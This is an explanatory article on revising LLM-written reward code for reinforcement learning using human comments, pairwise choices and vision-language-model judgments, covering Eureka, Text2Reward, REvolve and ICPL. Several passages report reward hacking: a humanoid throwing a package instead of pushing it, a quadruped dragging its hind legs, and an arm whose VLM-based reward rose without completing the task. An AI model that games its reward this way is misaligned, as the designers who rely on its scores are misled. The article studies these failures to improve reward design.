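# Human and vision-language-model feedback for revising generated reward code

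## Generated reward code and the number that usually steers it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase the total reward it receives over time. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward function as R: S × A → ℝ, which assigns a real number to every pair of state and action. A rollout is a recorded run of a trained policy, as video, logged states or both.

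Designers tell an agent what they want mainly through its reward function, which they find hard to write. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal. Since 2023, several groups have used large language models to write the reward as program code and revise it based on training results. Most of these systems use a number, such as a success rate, to guide the revisions. Others use feedback from people who watch recordings of the agent, or from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text.

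### What reward code looks like

Reward code is usually a weighted sum of named components, each computed from variables that the simulator exposes. Suppose someone tells a four-legged robot to trot, and a language model writes a first version that rewards forward speed and penalizes deviation from a body height of 0.3 metres.

```python
def compute_reward(speed, height):
    speed_reward = speed
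    height_penalty = 0.5 * abs(height - 0.3)
    total = speed_reward - height_penalty
    return total, {"speed_reward": speed_reward,
                   "height_penalty": height_penalty}
```

The reward is r = speed − 0.5·|height − 0.3|. The code's first output is this total, which the agent trains on. The second output lists the components separately, so anyone can log them and see which ones the agent is improving.

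Rewards used in practice have more terms. *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) lists eighteen for a controller on a real quadruped, including velocity tracking, body height, foot slip, joint torque and collisions of the thigh or calf. It also combines the terms differently, multiplying the task reward by an exponential of the penalties. This keeps the total positive and prevents accumulated penalties from training the robot not to walk.

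### Eureka's loop

Most later work builds on Eureka or compares against it. Eureka's first prompt contains a short task description ("To make the humanoid run as fast as possible"), the part of the simulator's source code that exposes the state and action variables, and general formatting advice, including a request to return each reward component separately. It contains no examples and no task-specific template.

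Eureka draws 16 reward functions independently from that prompt. Drawing many guards against code that fails to run, and in every environment Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. But the 16 are less varied than they look. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) examines samples from a single round on a simulated "ant" task and finds pairs that differ in little more than a variable's name, such as forward_velocity_reward in one and velocity_reward in the other. Training a policy on both functions in such a pair adds almost no information.

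Eureka trains a policy on every reward function that runs, in a simulator fast enough to make this practical. A candidate is one version of the code together with the policy trained on it. A fitness function F then scores each policy, separately from the reward it was trained on. The benchmarks supply F, which is generally short. For opening a cabinet, F is 1 if the door has moved past a threshold and 0 otherwise. For the running humanoid, it amounts to forward speed, and for a quadruped that follows commanded velocities, it is the negative of the tracking error. Eureka keeps only the candidate with the highest score.

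The next prompt includes the winner's code, the value of each component at intervals during training, each component's maximum, mean and minimum, and the same figures for F. It also gives the language model rules of thumb for using these figures. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a component's value hardly changes, the agent cannot optimise it as written, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should scale it down.

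In one logged round on the humanoid, for example, the velocity component rose from 1.05 to about 204 while the posture component stayed near 3.27. GPT-4, the language model in these experiments, wrote that the posture component was having little effect, rescaled both components and added a third that penalised energy use. The best fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

A full run has five rounds of 16 samples, and Ma and colleagues made five runs per task, so a single task could require 400 candidates. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks. The component statistics in the feedback account for part of that result. When the researchers left only the values of F in the feedback, the average normalised score on one of the two groups of tasks fell by 28.6%. They attribute the drop to the fact that F rates the policy as a whole, so it doesn't show which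 line of code helped or hurt.

Loops of this kind are still used. *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for robot navigation, gives the language model the raw values of several performance metrics for each candidate reward, so that the model can work on whichever metrics are weak.

### The reward design problem

The formal statement behind Eureka comes from a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. A reward design problem consists of a world model M (the states, the actions and the rules by which one state leads to another), a space 𝓡 of possible reward functions, a learning algorithm A that turns any reward function R into a policy A(R), and a fitness function F that gives any policy a real number. The task is to find

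R* = arg max F(A(R)), over all R in 𝓡.

Eureka's version adds that every part is available as code and that the goal arrives as a string of text.

R scores each step to give the agent something to learn from, while F scores the finished policy. Training the agent directly on F can fail even when F is available. In the cabinet example, F stays at zero until the door is open, and an arm moving at random may never open it, so the agent has nothing to learn from. A good R rewards intermediate progress, such as moving the hand closer to the handle. Searching for such an R takes a lot of computation because the only way to find F(A(R)) for each candidate is to train a policy on R and score it.

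Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, change only the score function, which takes the policy and the instruction as arguments and measures how well the behaviour fits the instruction. This is a more demanding standard than benchmarks usually apply, where a package at its target counts as delivered however it got there. If the instruction was to push the package gently, how it got there is part of the task.

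### When F is missing

All of this assumes that there is an F to use. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents for a racing game, assumes that no F is accessible during the search. Its examples are a humanoid doing a back flip and a driver who should "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship". Most people would recognise either behaviour on sight, but few could write a formula for it. Even where a good measure exists, it may be impractical to use, for instance if it requires an expert opinion on every candidate.

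Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, turn this into an objection to Eureka's whole design. They call it a chicken-and-egg dilemma: anybody able to design a good fitness measure could arguably have designed a good reward just as easily, so a method that needs the first saves little work on the second. (Their own F comes from human evaluators and returns comments along with a score.)

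The objection holds for some tasks but not others. For opening a cabinet, F takes one line, but the reward is laborious to get right. Many of Eureka's 29 tasks are similar because the goal is an end state that a threshold can check. Considerate driving is different because the goal depends on how the car drives throughout. A formula for it would have to list the same things as the reward, such as distance to other cars and harshness of braking, and weigh them against one another, which is the problem the designer hoped to avoid.

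Another option is to have the language model write F as well. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) does this with LEARN-Opt, a system that generates its own evaluation metrics. On the control tasks tested, its peak performance was similar to that of a variant with predefined metrics. But people had already written adequate metrics for those tasks. If the model leaves the hind legs out of the reward for trotting, there is no particular reason to expect it to include them in the metric.

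### When F is met in the wrong way

F can also mislead when it is available. Lee and colleagues instructed a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it gently to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package to the target instead, and the benchmark counted this as a success. They ran Eureka with GPT-5, the same model as in their own system, so the age of the original GPT-4 does not explain the failure. On their shorter tabletop tasks, such as picking up a cube, Eureka's policies both succeeded and followed the instructions well, because there are fewer improper ways to reach the goal.

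A legged robot can score well while moving unnaturally. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports a quadruped that tracked its commanded velocities with a 100% success rate but whose movement at low speed looked plainly unnatural. *ROOT* (2026) describes the case behind the invented example above, in which a robot told to trot forward may earn a high reward by pulling itself along on its front legs and dragging the hind ones. Margolis and Agrawal explain that this can happen because walking on flat ground constrains the velocity of the body but not the movement of the legs, so many gaits solve the task equally well.

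In a trot, diagonally opposite feet move together. Suppose that training on the reward r given earlier produced policy A, which trots, and policy B, which drags its hind legs. A plausible F is the distance covered in ten seconds.

| | Policy A (trots) | Policy B (drags its hind legs) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| Body height | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| speed_reward | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| height_penalty | 0 | 0 |
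| Total reward | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| F, distance in 10 s | 10 m | 10 m |

The values match in every row, so the fitness score gives no reason to prefer A, and the component statistics give the language model no sign that anything is wrong. A few seconds of video would show the difference. Lee and colleagues criticize Eureka more generally because different failures can look numerically identical, in which case the feedback doesn't indicate how to revise the code.

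### Selection and diagnosis

Feedback in such a loop is used to select which candidate to keep for the next round and to diagnose what to change in the code. Eureka uses numbers for both, selecting by F and diagnosing from component statistics. A judge who watches rollouts can take over selection, diagnosis, or both.

In the trotting robot example, a judge who sees both videos and picks A has chosen correctly. But A and B share the same code, which still rewards dragging as much as trotting, so the next training run may well produce another robot that drags its legs. Selection improves the reward only when the candidates have different code and one version is better. A remark such as "the hind legs are dragging" lets the language model infer that the reward lacks a term for the feet and add one.

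Such a term is possible to write. Margolis and Agrawal describe a gait by three timing offsets between pairs of feet, (0.5, 0, 0) for a trot and (0, 0, 0.5) for a pace, in which the feet on the same side move together. Two of their eighteen reward terms check the feet against that timing. The first reward lacked any hint that foot timing mattered. A diagnosis can still fail to help if the simulator does not expose foot contacts or the model turns the diagnosis into the wrong formula.

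The judge may be a person or a VLM. A person is more likely to know what the instruction meant, although sometimes only after watching the agent. Ma and colleagues point out in the Gran Turismo study that users refine their idea of good behaviour this way. But people are slow, and comparing every pair of 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons per round. A VLM can make all of these comparisons, but it makes errors that a person would not. *RoboReward* (2026) shows Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, scoring a robot that was told to put a toy on a towel and another that was told to open a drawer. It gave full marks to the first, which was still holding the toy above the towel, and two out of five to the second, which had opened the drawer.

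Other work uses a VLM's score as the reward during training, instead of asking the VLM to judge rollouts of a policy trained on reward code. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) trained a humanoid this way, without reward code. It rendered each state as an image and used as the reward the similarity, according to the image-and-text model CLIP, between that image and a phrase such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". By one rater's count, the humanoid learned five of eight poses with 100% success, and never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. A policy trained directly on the VLM's judgments drifts towards whatever the VLM overrates. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm on a VLM's verdicts of success or failure, and the rewards rose although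 the arm never completed the task. With reward code, the policy trains on a formula, and the VLM sees only some finished rollouts each round. A person can read the formula, and evaluating it takes little compute, which matters when a single policy takes 50 million simulator steps, as in Lee and colleagues' tabletop tasks. The VLM's mistakes can still reach the policy, but only through a wrong choice of candidate or a wrong edit to the code.

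## Written human comments on recorded behaviour

The simplest replacement for the fitness score is a written human comment. After training, a person watches a recorded rollout and writes down what is wrong with it. The comment goes into the next prompt with the old reward code, and the language model writes a new version. If the loop trains only one candidate per round, there are no candidates to choose between, so the comment serves only to diagnose problems.

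### From a comment to a change in the code

Suppose someone watches the robot that should trot and writes "the hind legs drag". The language model first has to work out which component is at fault. Here neither is, since the robot reached the right speed and the right height, so the reward must be missing something.

Next, the model needs a simulator variable that measures the complaint. Dragging could show up in how high the hind feet lift, how much force they carry or when they land. Timing is the best choice because it is what defines a trot. If the simulator reports foot contacts, the code can compute c, the share of the robot's steps on which diagonally opposite feet land together. The model can then add a term for it:

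r = speed − 0.5·|height − 0.3| + 0.5·c

(The agent needs a reward at every time step, so real code would pay 0.5 for as long as the robot's latest step was a correct one. Over a whole run this averages out at about 0.5·c.)

If c is 0.9 for policy A, which trots, and 0.2 for policy B, which drags its hind legs, A now scores 1.45 and B scores 1.10.

The comment doesn't give a weight for the new term, so 0.5 is a guess. At that weight, dragging lowers the reward by 0.35, but a robot that can drag itself along at 1.4 m/s gains more than that from the speed term. The model could raise the weight to 1.0 or gate the speed term, which means rewarding speed only when some condition holds. A simple gate here multiplies speed by c. The table compares these options for four policies, assuming that the height penalty stays at zero.

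| Policy | Speed (m/s) | c | Old reward | Adding 0.5·c | Adding 1.0·c | Gate: speed × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trots | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.90 | 0.90 |
| B: drags its hind legs | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| Drags them at higher speed | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 0.28 |
| Bounces on all four feet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With the gate, a dragging robot would have to reach 4.5 m/s to match the trotting one. But early in training, a robot that can't yet trot would earn almost nothing for moving forward, so it would have little to learn from.

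The bouncing robot scores higher than the trotting one under all three revisions because it lands on all four feet at once, so its diagonal feet always land together. The comment was accurate and the variable was relevant, but the formula also rewards gaits other than trotting. Someone would have to see the bouncing in the next video and write a second comment, which is why these loops usually need several rounds.

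### Stacking a cube and lying down

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) built this loop around GPT-4. Its motivating example is a robot that has to open a cabinet. The robot may pull on the edge of the door, which could damage the furniture and itself. A success check would accept this, but a person watching the video can write "use the door handles".

Their main test was Stack Cube, a task in which a robot arm has to pick up a cube, place it on another one and let go, leaving it still. GPT-4 could not reliably write a working reward for this at the first attempt. The researchers generated three reward functions "zero-shot", with no example in the prompt, and three "few-shot", with one expert-written reward from a similar task as an example. They then wrote two rounds of comments themselves, looking only at the rollout video and the learning curve, as an ordinary user would, and not at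 the code.

Starting from the few-shot rewards, the success rate rose from zero to one and training converged faster. The zero-shot rewards improved less, and one likely reason is the structure of the code. On similar tasks, Xie and colleagues found that few-shot code used conditional statements to separate approaching, grasping and lifting, while zero-shot code added up the rewards for all the stages. When the code has stages and the arm never lets go of the cube, the language model can revise the release stage alone. In one long sum, the reward for holding the cube may still outweigh the reward for releasing it, and the model has to rebalance all the terms. Xie and colleagues suggest generating the stages first and adding detailed terms interactively, but leave this to future work.

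This evidence is promising but limited, covering one manipulation task with three samples per method. The learning curves compare the code before and after each comment with an expert's reward. They don't include code that GPT-4 rewrote without a comment, so some of the gain could come from having another try. Stack Cube also has a success check, so the experiment shows comments helping on a task where numerical feedback was already available.

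Their other example is closer to the case where no numerical measure exists. They instructed a simulated four-legged "ant" to lie down, without specifying which way up it should be. After watching the result, the user wrote that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", and the policy trained on the revised reward did what the user wanted. In a separate evaluation of first-attempt rewards, the researchers watched 100 rollouts for the same instruction and counted 98 as successes. That count depends on what a judge accepts as lying down, and the user's comment changed that criterion.

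### Teaching a humanoid to run

Ma and colleagues tried written comments on Eureka's humanoid, also in 2023 and with GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of the usual 16, and a comment replaced the whole automatic report, including the component statistics and the fitness score. They kept the comments as colloquial as possible, so that writing them would take no expertise. The experiment produced five versions of the reward, with four comments between them.

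| Version | What changed in the reward code | What the next comment pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewards forward speed; penalizes energy use, joints near their limits and falling | The robot moves by jumping forward from a squat |
| 2 | Adds rewards for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground | It walks like a duck, with its torso very low |
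| 3 | Doubles the upright term, rewards torso height and sets the whole reward to −1 if the torso is below 1.0 | It hops on one foot |
| 4 | Adds a penalty for uneven use of the legs and sets the reward to −1 for fast rotation; drops both height terms | The penalty for a low torso has disappeared |
| 5 | Restores the penalty for a low torso | (final version) |

The second comment is the clearest case of a person supplying something the code lacked. The upright term in version 2 measures how far the torso tilts. A robot waddling in a deep squat can keep its torso vertical and earn this reward in full. The comment that the torso was "very low" identified the problem as height, which the simulator reports directly. Version 3 used that variable as a gate, and the next comment contained no complaint about a duck walk.

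In version 4, GPT-4 removed the height terms, although nobody had asked it to and the code containing them was in its prompt. It also wrote that it could increase the reward for an upright torso, but left the weight at 2. In the last comment, the commenter therefore addressed the code rather than the robot's behaviour, and asked GPT-4 to restore the lost penalty. Someone who saw only the videos could not have written this comment, and might not have noticed the problem until the duck walk returned. Version 5 restored the penalty but not the separate reward for height.

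Some of the new terms did not measure what their names suggest. The reward function receives the humanoid's state as a list of 108 numbers, and the term feet_off_ground checks whether entries 54 and 55 are zero. According to the observation code in GPT-4's prompt, these entries hold the forces at two joints, and the force sensor readings only start at entry 75. The term also sums its result over all the simulated humanoids training in parallel, so each gets the same penalty whatever its own feet are doing.

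The term for alternating legs has a similar weakness. It rewards the difference between the first two joint positions in the list, but the observation code doesn't specify which joints those are. Ma and colleagues print the joint list for another version of the humanoid, and the first joints in that list belong to the abdomen. Even if both joints were in the legs, a robot could earn the reward by keeping one leg forward.

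The humanoid did alternate its legs after this revision, but Eureka trains a policy only once on each intermediate reward, so the new gait may have come from another term or from chance. An improvement after a comment is therefore weak evidence that the edit worked the way the language model described. Reading the component names isn't enough to check this either, because the formulas here were wrong even though the names were right.

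Ma and colleagues tested the final policy by showing two videos in random order to 20 students uninvolved in the research. One showed the humanoid trained with comments, and the other showed the best humanoid from the original Eureka. Fifteen students preferred the one trained with comments, although it moved about a quarter slower, with a forward velocity of 5.58 against 7.53. The original Eureka selects by forward speed on this task, so it would have rejected the policy most raters preferred. The method with comments also used only five reward functions, whereas a single full run of Eureka generates 80.

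If the raters had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would come up about 4% of the time. The vote is therefore good evidence that people preferred this humanoid to the other one. It is much weaker evidence of how often four comments would produce a better gait, because the raters all compared the same two videos, and one of these came from a single sequence of comments.

Outsiders judged the result in this study, but the researchers wrote the comments in both experiments. Neither experiment therefore tested Xie and colleagues' claim that people who know nothing about programming or reinforcement learning can use their loop. Both used a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes with list entries and lose fewer terms, but a better model cannot recover information that a comment leaves out.

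### Vague comments and hidden causes

A comment such as "it looks unnatural" could refer to the timing of the feet, the posture or the jerkiness of the movement. Each needs a different reward term, so the language model has to guess which is meant. The third comment on the humanoid was partly ambiguous in this way. The person reported that the robot was hopping on one foot but asked only for "upright running behavior", and GPT-4 generated a penalty for rotation as well as one for uneven leg use. One way to reduce the guessing is to restrict what people can write, as REvolve does with tick boxes.

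People may be best at pointing out which quantity matters. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues gave Eureka a human-written reward as its starting point on several tasks for a pair of robot hands. The revised rewards did better than both the human originals and the ones Eureka wrote from scratch. On one task, throwing an object from one hand to the other, the success rate was 33% with the human reward and 64% with the revised one. The researchers argue that designers generally know which variables are relevant but are less good at building a reward from them. If they are right, "the torso is very low" is a better comment than "it looks wrong" or a suggested formula.

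Even a precise comment usually describes a symptom. Suppose the arm in Stack Cube never lets go of the cube. The video looks the same whether the reward for holding the cube is too large, the reward for releasing it is missing, or the code is fine and training stopped too early. In the last case, the code should not be edited.

Component statistics can often separate these explanations. If a release reward stays at zero throughout training, the arm has never let go, even by accident, and the revision should address whatever keeps it holding on. If the reward is small but still rising at the end, more training may be enough. When Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic report with comments, they withheld these statistics from GPT-4, although their own ablation had shown that Eureka does worse without them. A prompt can include both statistics and comments. The Gran Turismo study, for instance,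 compares its system with and without human comments.

### Complaints that no variable can express

A clear comment that identifies the right cause can still have no effect if the code lacks access to what the comment describes. If the simulator doesn't report foot contacts, the reward code cannot compute c for the trotting robot. Eureka's prompt allows the model to introduce new input variables "under no circumstance", which is sensible because code that refers to a nonexistent variable will crash. The model then has to ignore the comment or find a substitute among the available variables. For trotting, it might compare the angles of the leg joints, but the joints can move in the right rhythm while the feet stay on the ground.

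The remaining option is for a person to add the variable. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, include this step in a system that trains driving policies in CARLA, a driving simulator. GPT-4o, a VLM, plans each stage of training, writes the reward code and chooses the traffic conditions in which the car practises. Human experts write the initial observation code, which lists the variables that a reward may use.

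If GPT-4o proposes a reward component that needs a variable outside this list, the system puts the request into a fixed format and flags it for a human expert. Before the next round, the expert checks whether the simulator can supply the variable and whether it would be useful. If so, the expert adds it to the observation code so that later versions of the reward can use it.

One of the reward functions that Peng and colleagues print shows why this might matter. Its eight inputs are whether the car has arrived, whether it is keeping to its lane, its progress, acceleration and speed, the speed limit, whether it has collided and whether it has run out of time. Suppose these were the only variables available and a passenger complained that the car follows other vehicles too closely. None of the eight measures the gap, and the closest, the collision variable, changes only when the car crashes.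 But the simulator tracks every vehicle's position, so an expert could expose the distance to the car in front, and penalising short gaps would then take one line of code.

In Peng and colleagues' system, GPT-4o requests a new variable based on its own analysis, not a person's complaint about a video. The same procedure could use human comments, but the researchers did not test that. In dense traffic, their policy completed 93% of overtaking trials, compared with 62% for a policy trained on an expert's reward and 85% for LearningFlow, an earlier system that also generates rewards and practice conditions. These results do not show how much the added variables contribute, because the systems differ in many ways and the comparison did not include a version with a fixed list of variables. The only part the researchers removed separately in this comparison was the planning role, and without it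 the success rate fell to 89%.

Adding a variable also requires an expert who knows what the simulator computes, can judge whether a reward should depend on that variable, and can edit the observation code. By contrast, anyone who can watch a video can write that a car drives too close to the one in front.

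## Human choices between recordings as the fitness score

People often find it easier to choose the better of two recordings than to explain what is wrong with either. One choice carries little information, but many choices can rank a set of policies, and the ranking can replace the fitness score. REvolve converts the choices into numbers, while a system called ICPL passes them straight to the language model.

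### A score and a text

In the reward design problem, F takes a policy and returns a number. Hazra and colleagues, who first posted REvolve in June 2024 and published it at the ICLR conference in 2025, redefine F so that it returns a score and a text:

F(A(R)) = (score, text)

In REvolve, both the fitness score and the text feedback come from people. A rater watches two videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long and showing a different policy, and chooses the better one. The rater also ticks boxes for what was good or bad in the behaviour. REvolve turns the choices into the score, which it uses for selection, and the ticks into text, which the language model uses for diagnosis.

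Tick boxes reduce the guesswork that vague comments cause and make it easy to combine answers from several raters. But raters can only report what is on the list, so if no box covers a car creeping through junctions, the language model gets no feedback about it.

The list also matters for the chicken-and-egg dilemma that Hazra and colleagues raise against Eureka, because it shows that REvolve avoids the harder part of writing F but not all of it. Whoever writes the boxes still has to name the qualities that make up good driving, much as someone writing a fitness formula would. They don't have to say how to measure each quality or how much it counts, because the raters weigh the qualities against one another every time they choose a video.

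### How choices become Elo ratings

REvolve computes the score with the Elo system, which chess uses to rate players. Each candidate has a rating R. Before candidates A and B meet, the system computes the share of comparisons that A should win:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the rater has chosen, A's rating becomes

R_A′ = R_A + K·(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. REvolve uses K = 32.

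If both candidates are rated 1500, E_A is 0.5, so the winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and the loser drops by 16. If a candidate rated 1500 is compared with one rated 1600, its expected share is 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or about 0.36. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points. If the favourite wins, the ratings change by only 11.5 points, because that result was more likely.

The same formula shows how to read a gap between two ratings.

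| Rating gap | Expected share of wins for the higher-rated candidate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Since the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up, the average rating in a closed group never changes. A rating therefore only shows how a candidate compares with others in its group. If raters only compare cars from the same round, the ratings in rounds 1 and 5 will both average 1500, even if every car in round 5 drives better than every car in round 1. To measure progress between rounds, raters must also compare some cars from different rounds.

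Ratings are also noisy when each candidate appears in few comparisons. A candidate with a 60% chance of beating any opponent rated 1500 will lose at least three of five such comparisons about 32% of the time and end up rated below average. Disagreement between raters is one source of this noise. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), people compared pairs of generated robot videos against a real one, after an introduction to the task and with hints on how to rate. Their agreement had a kappa of about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If raters pick each side equally often, two raters agree on about 70% of pairs.

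With K fixed at 32, a choice the rater found almost impossible to make moves the ratings as much as an obvious one. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), which applies Elo to the evolution of AI agents, multiplies each update by the judge model's confidence in its verdict, so less confident verdicts move the ratings less. A human rater could give a similar measure of confidence by marking each choice as narrow or clear.

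A Bradley–Terry model can also turn choices into a ranking, and Ma and colleagues fit one to all the pairs in the Gran Turismo study. *Tournament of Prompts* (2025) evolves prompts using Elo as the fitness score, an idea it takes partly from REvolve. It cites evidence that Elo gave more robust rankings than Bradley–Terry on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. It also notes that the original Elo system does not handle ties, which matters when videos look equally good.

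### Evolving the code

Eureka keeps only the winning reward function from each round, while REvolve maintains a population of them, divided into 13 sub-populations. REvolve's language model writes new reward functions by mutation, which alters one existing function, or by crossover, which combines components from two.

An invented driving example shows how the ticks can guide this. Reward P contains a penalty for jerky movement, and its car drives smoothly but drifts in its lane. Reward Q contains a penalty for distance from the lane's centre, and its car stays centred but brakes hard.

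- P: r = progress − 0.2·jerk
- Q: r = progress − 1.0·lane_offset
- Crossover: r = progress − 0.2·jerk − 1.0·lane_offset

If raters prefer P's car, their choice alone gives the language model a reason to keep P but no reason to take anything from Q. If they also tick smoothness as good for P and lane keeping as good for Q, the model can combine P's smoothness component with Q's lane-keeping component. It still has to guess the weights, as it did with written comments, and raters have to judge the result from the next set of videos.

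A new candidate stays in its sub-population if its rating is at least the group's average. In a group with candidates rated 1520 and 1480, a newcomer rated 1505 stays, although it isn't the best, and raises the average from 1500 to about 1502. Newcomers admitted this way never lower the average, so the standard tends to rise while runners-up survive. Keeping runners-up helps when a mediocre reward contains one good component that a later crossover can use. Separate groups also stop one early success from taking over the whole population, which is a risk because the samples in a single Eureka round can be very similar.

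However, the groups are small. REvolve trains 16 candidates per round, so if it spreads them evenly, each of the 13 groups receives about one. The average that determines whether a new candidate is kept is then computed from a few noisy ratings, and some good rewards will fall just below it by chance.

### What the REvolve experiments can and cannot separate

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on driving, humanoid running and a robot hand. A run had seven rounds of 16 candidates, or 112 trained policies, so the method takes a lot of time and computing. They ran REvolve and Eureka each with human feedback and with automatic feedback, using two random seeds. New raters then compared the final policies, and the researchers ranked the methods by Elo. Agents trained on REvolve's rewards outperformed those from the other methods.

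Using fresh raters was sensible because the people who steered the search might have favoured behaviour they had come to expect. But the fresh raters also judged the policies by watching them, so they could share any mistake that comes from relying on what is visible. For example, a car that looks smooth from the camera's position but leaves too little margin at junctions could impress both groups.

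Among the four versions, comparing REvolve with Eureka under the same kind of feedback tests whether evolving a population works better than keeping one winner. Comparing human with automatic feedback within either method is harder to interpret because the human versions replace both the fitness score and the text feedback.

| | Automatic text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic score** | Tested | Not tested |
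| **Human score** | Not tested | Tested |

If the human version does better, the raters may have picked better candidates, their ticks may have helped the language model identify what to fix, or both. Finding out would require testing the other two combinations. If most of the improvement came from the ticks, a designer could use a formula to select candidates and ask people only for comments. Two seeds are also too few to show how much the outcome varies between runs.

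### ICPL: choices in the prompt

*ICPL* (In-Context Preference Learning; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the missing combinations, human choices with automatic text. It does not include a comparison with REvolve, so it can't settle that question directly, but it shows what choices can achieve when the person making them doesn't explain them.

The language model writes six reward functions per round and replaces any that don't run. After training, a person watches six videos and picks the best and the worst, without rating any of them. The next prompt omits the fitness score. It includes the code behind the two chosen videos, labelled as a good and a bad example, with an instruction to build on the good one. It also includes the component statistics for both, the statistics for the good examples from all earlier rounds, and another language model's description of how each good example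 differs from the one before.

A full run has five rounds. Finding the best of six videos takes five pairwise comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so each round needs nine and the five rounds need 45. Picking the overall winner from the five good examples takes four more, for a total of 49. ICPL keeps this number low by not collecting a full ranking, so the language model receives no information about how the four middle videos compare with one another.

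Yu and colleagues first simulated the person with a program that always picks the policies with the highest and lowest true scores. They compared ICPL with three methods of preference-based reinforcement learning, which use choices to train a separate model of the reward instead of writing code. On the ant, ICPL scored 12.04 after 49 simulated choices, while the best of the other methods scored 8.54 after 15,000. On the humanoid, the scores were 9.23 and 6.16.

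Part of that advantage comes from the language model's prior knowledge. When Yu and colleagues had it write 30 reward functions with no feedback and took the best, the scores were 9.35 for the ant and 8.31 for the humanoid, which already beat the other methods' results from 15,000 choices. A language model can include forward speed in a reward for running without seeing any video. ICPL raised the scores further, to 12.04 for the ant and 9.23 for the humanoid, and this gain is the evidence that it learns from choices. The gain makes up about three quarters of ICPL's lead over the other methods on the ant, but less than a third on the humanoid.

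The effect of the rest of the prompt is less clear. Removing the bad example, the earlier statistics and the descriptions of differences lowered the score on the humanoid and halved it on a cabinet-opening task. But the shorter prompt did slightly better on the quadcopter and both robot hands. Results vary so much between runs that these differences may be due to chance.

### The trial with volunteers

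The simulated person makes no mistakes, so Yu and colleagues repeated five of the tasks with five volunteers who had no experience with them. Each volunteer carried out five experiments. The table gives the best of five runs in each condition. For the quadcopter, the score is the negative of its distance from the target, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | No feedback | Simulated choices | Volunteers' choices |
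|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter: hover at a target | −0.0410 | −0.0195 | −0.0183 |
| Ant: run fast | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid: run fast | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand: turn an object | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand: turn an object | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues say the volunteers' results were equal to or slightly below the simulated ones, and better than those with no feedback on three of the five tasks. The volunteers' raw figures are higher than the no-feedback figures on all five tasks, but on the humanoid and the Allegro Hand the gain is only about 1%, much less than the variation between runs.

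The quadcopter result is also weak evidence, because its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, more than ten times the gap between runs with the volunteers' feedback and runs without feedback. The remaining gains, 19% for the ant and 13% for the Shadow Hand, are also smaller than the standard deviation of the runs without feedback.

However, the comparison puts the volunteers at a disadvantage. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that reports the same figures, explains that the best of the 30 candidates generated without feedback was selected using the true score, whereas in the volunteers' runs a person selected the winner from video. A designer with no fitness score could not have selected by true score, so the volunteers' choices are probably more useful in practice than the table suggests.

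The gap between volunteers and simulated choices may reflect a difference in language models as well as human error. The original ICPL paper reports that the volunteers worked with GPT-4o and the simulation with an older GPT-4. If the newer model wrote better rewards, the volunteers' mistakes lowered their scores more than the table shows.

### When raters misread the video

Yu and colleagues documented in detail one volunteer's choices on the humanoid task. The robot had to run as fast as possible, and the volunteer judged speed by how quickly each robot left the field of view. These are the six policies from the first round, with their true scores, which the volunteer could not see.

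| Policy | True score | The volunteer's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.593 | Rejected because it mostly spins |
| 1 | 2.744 | Slower |
| 2 | 4.520 | Chosen as the fastest |
| 3 | 0.192 | Rejected because it mostly spins |
| 4 | 2.517 | Slower |
| 5 | 5.937 | Judged slower than policy 2 |

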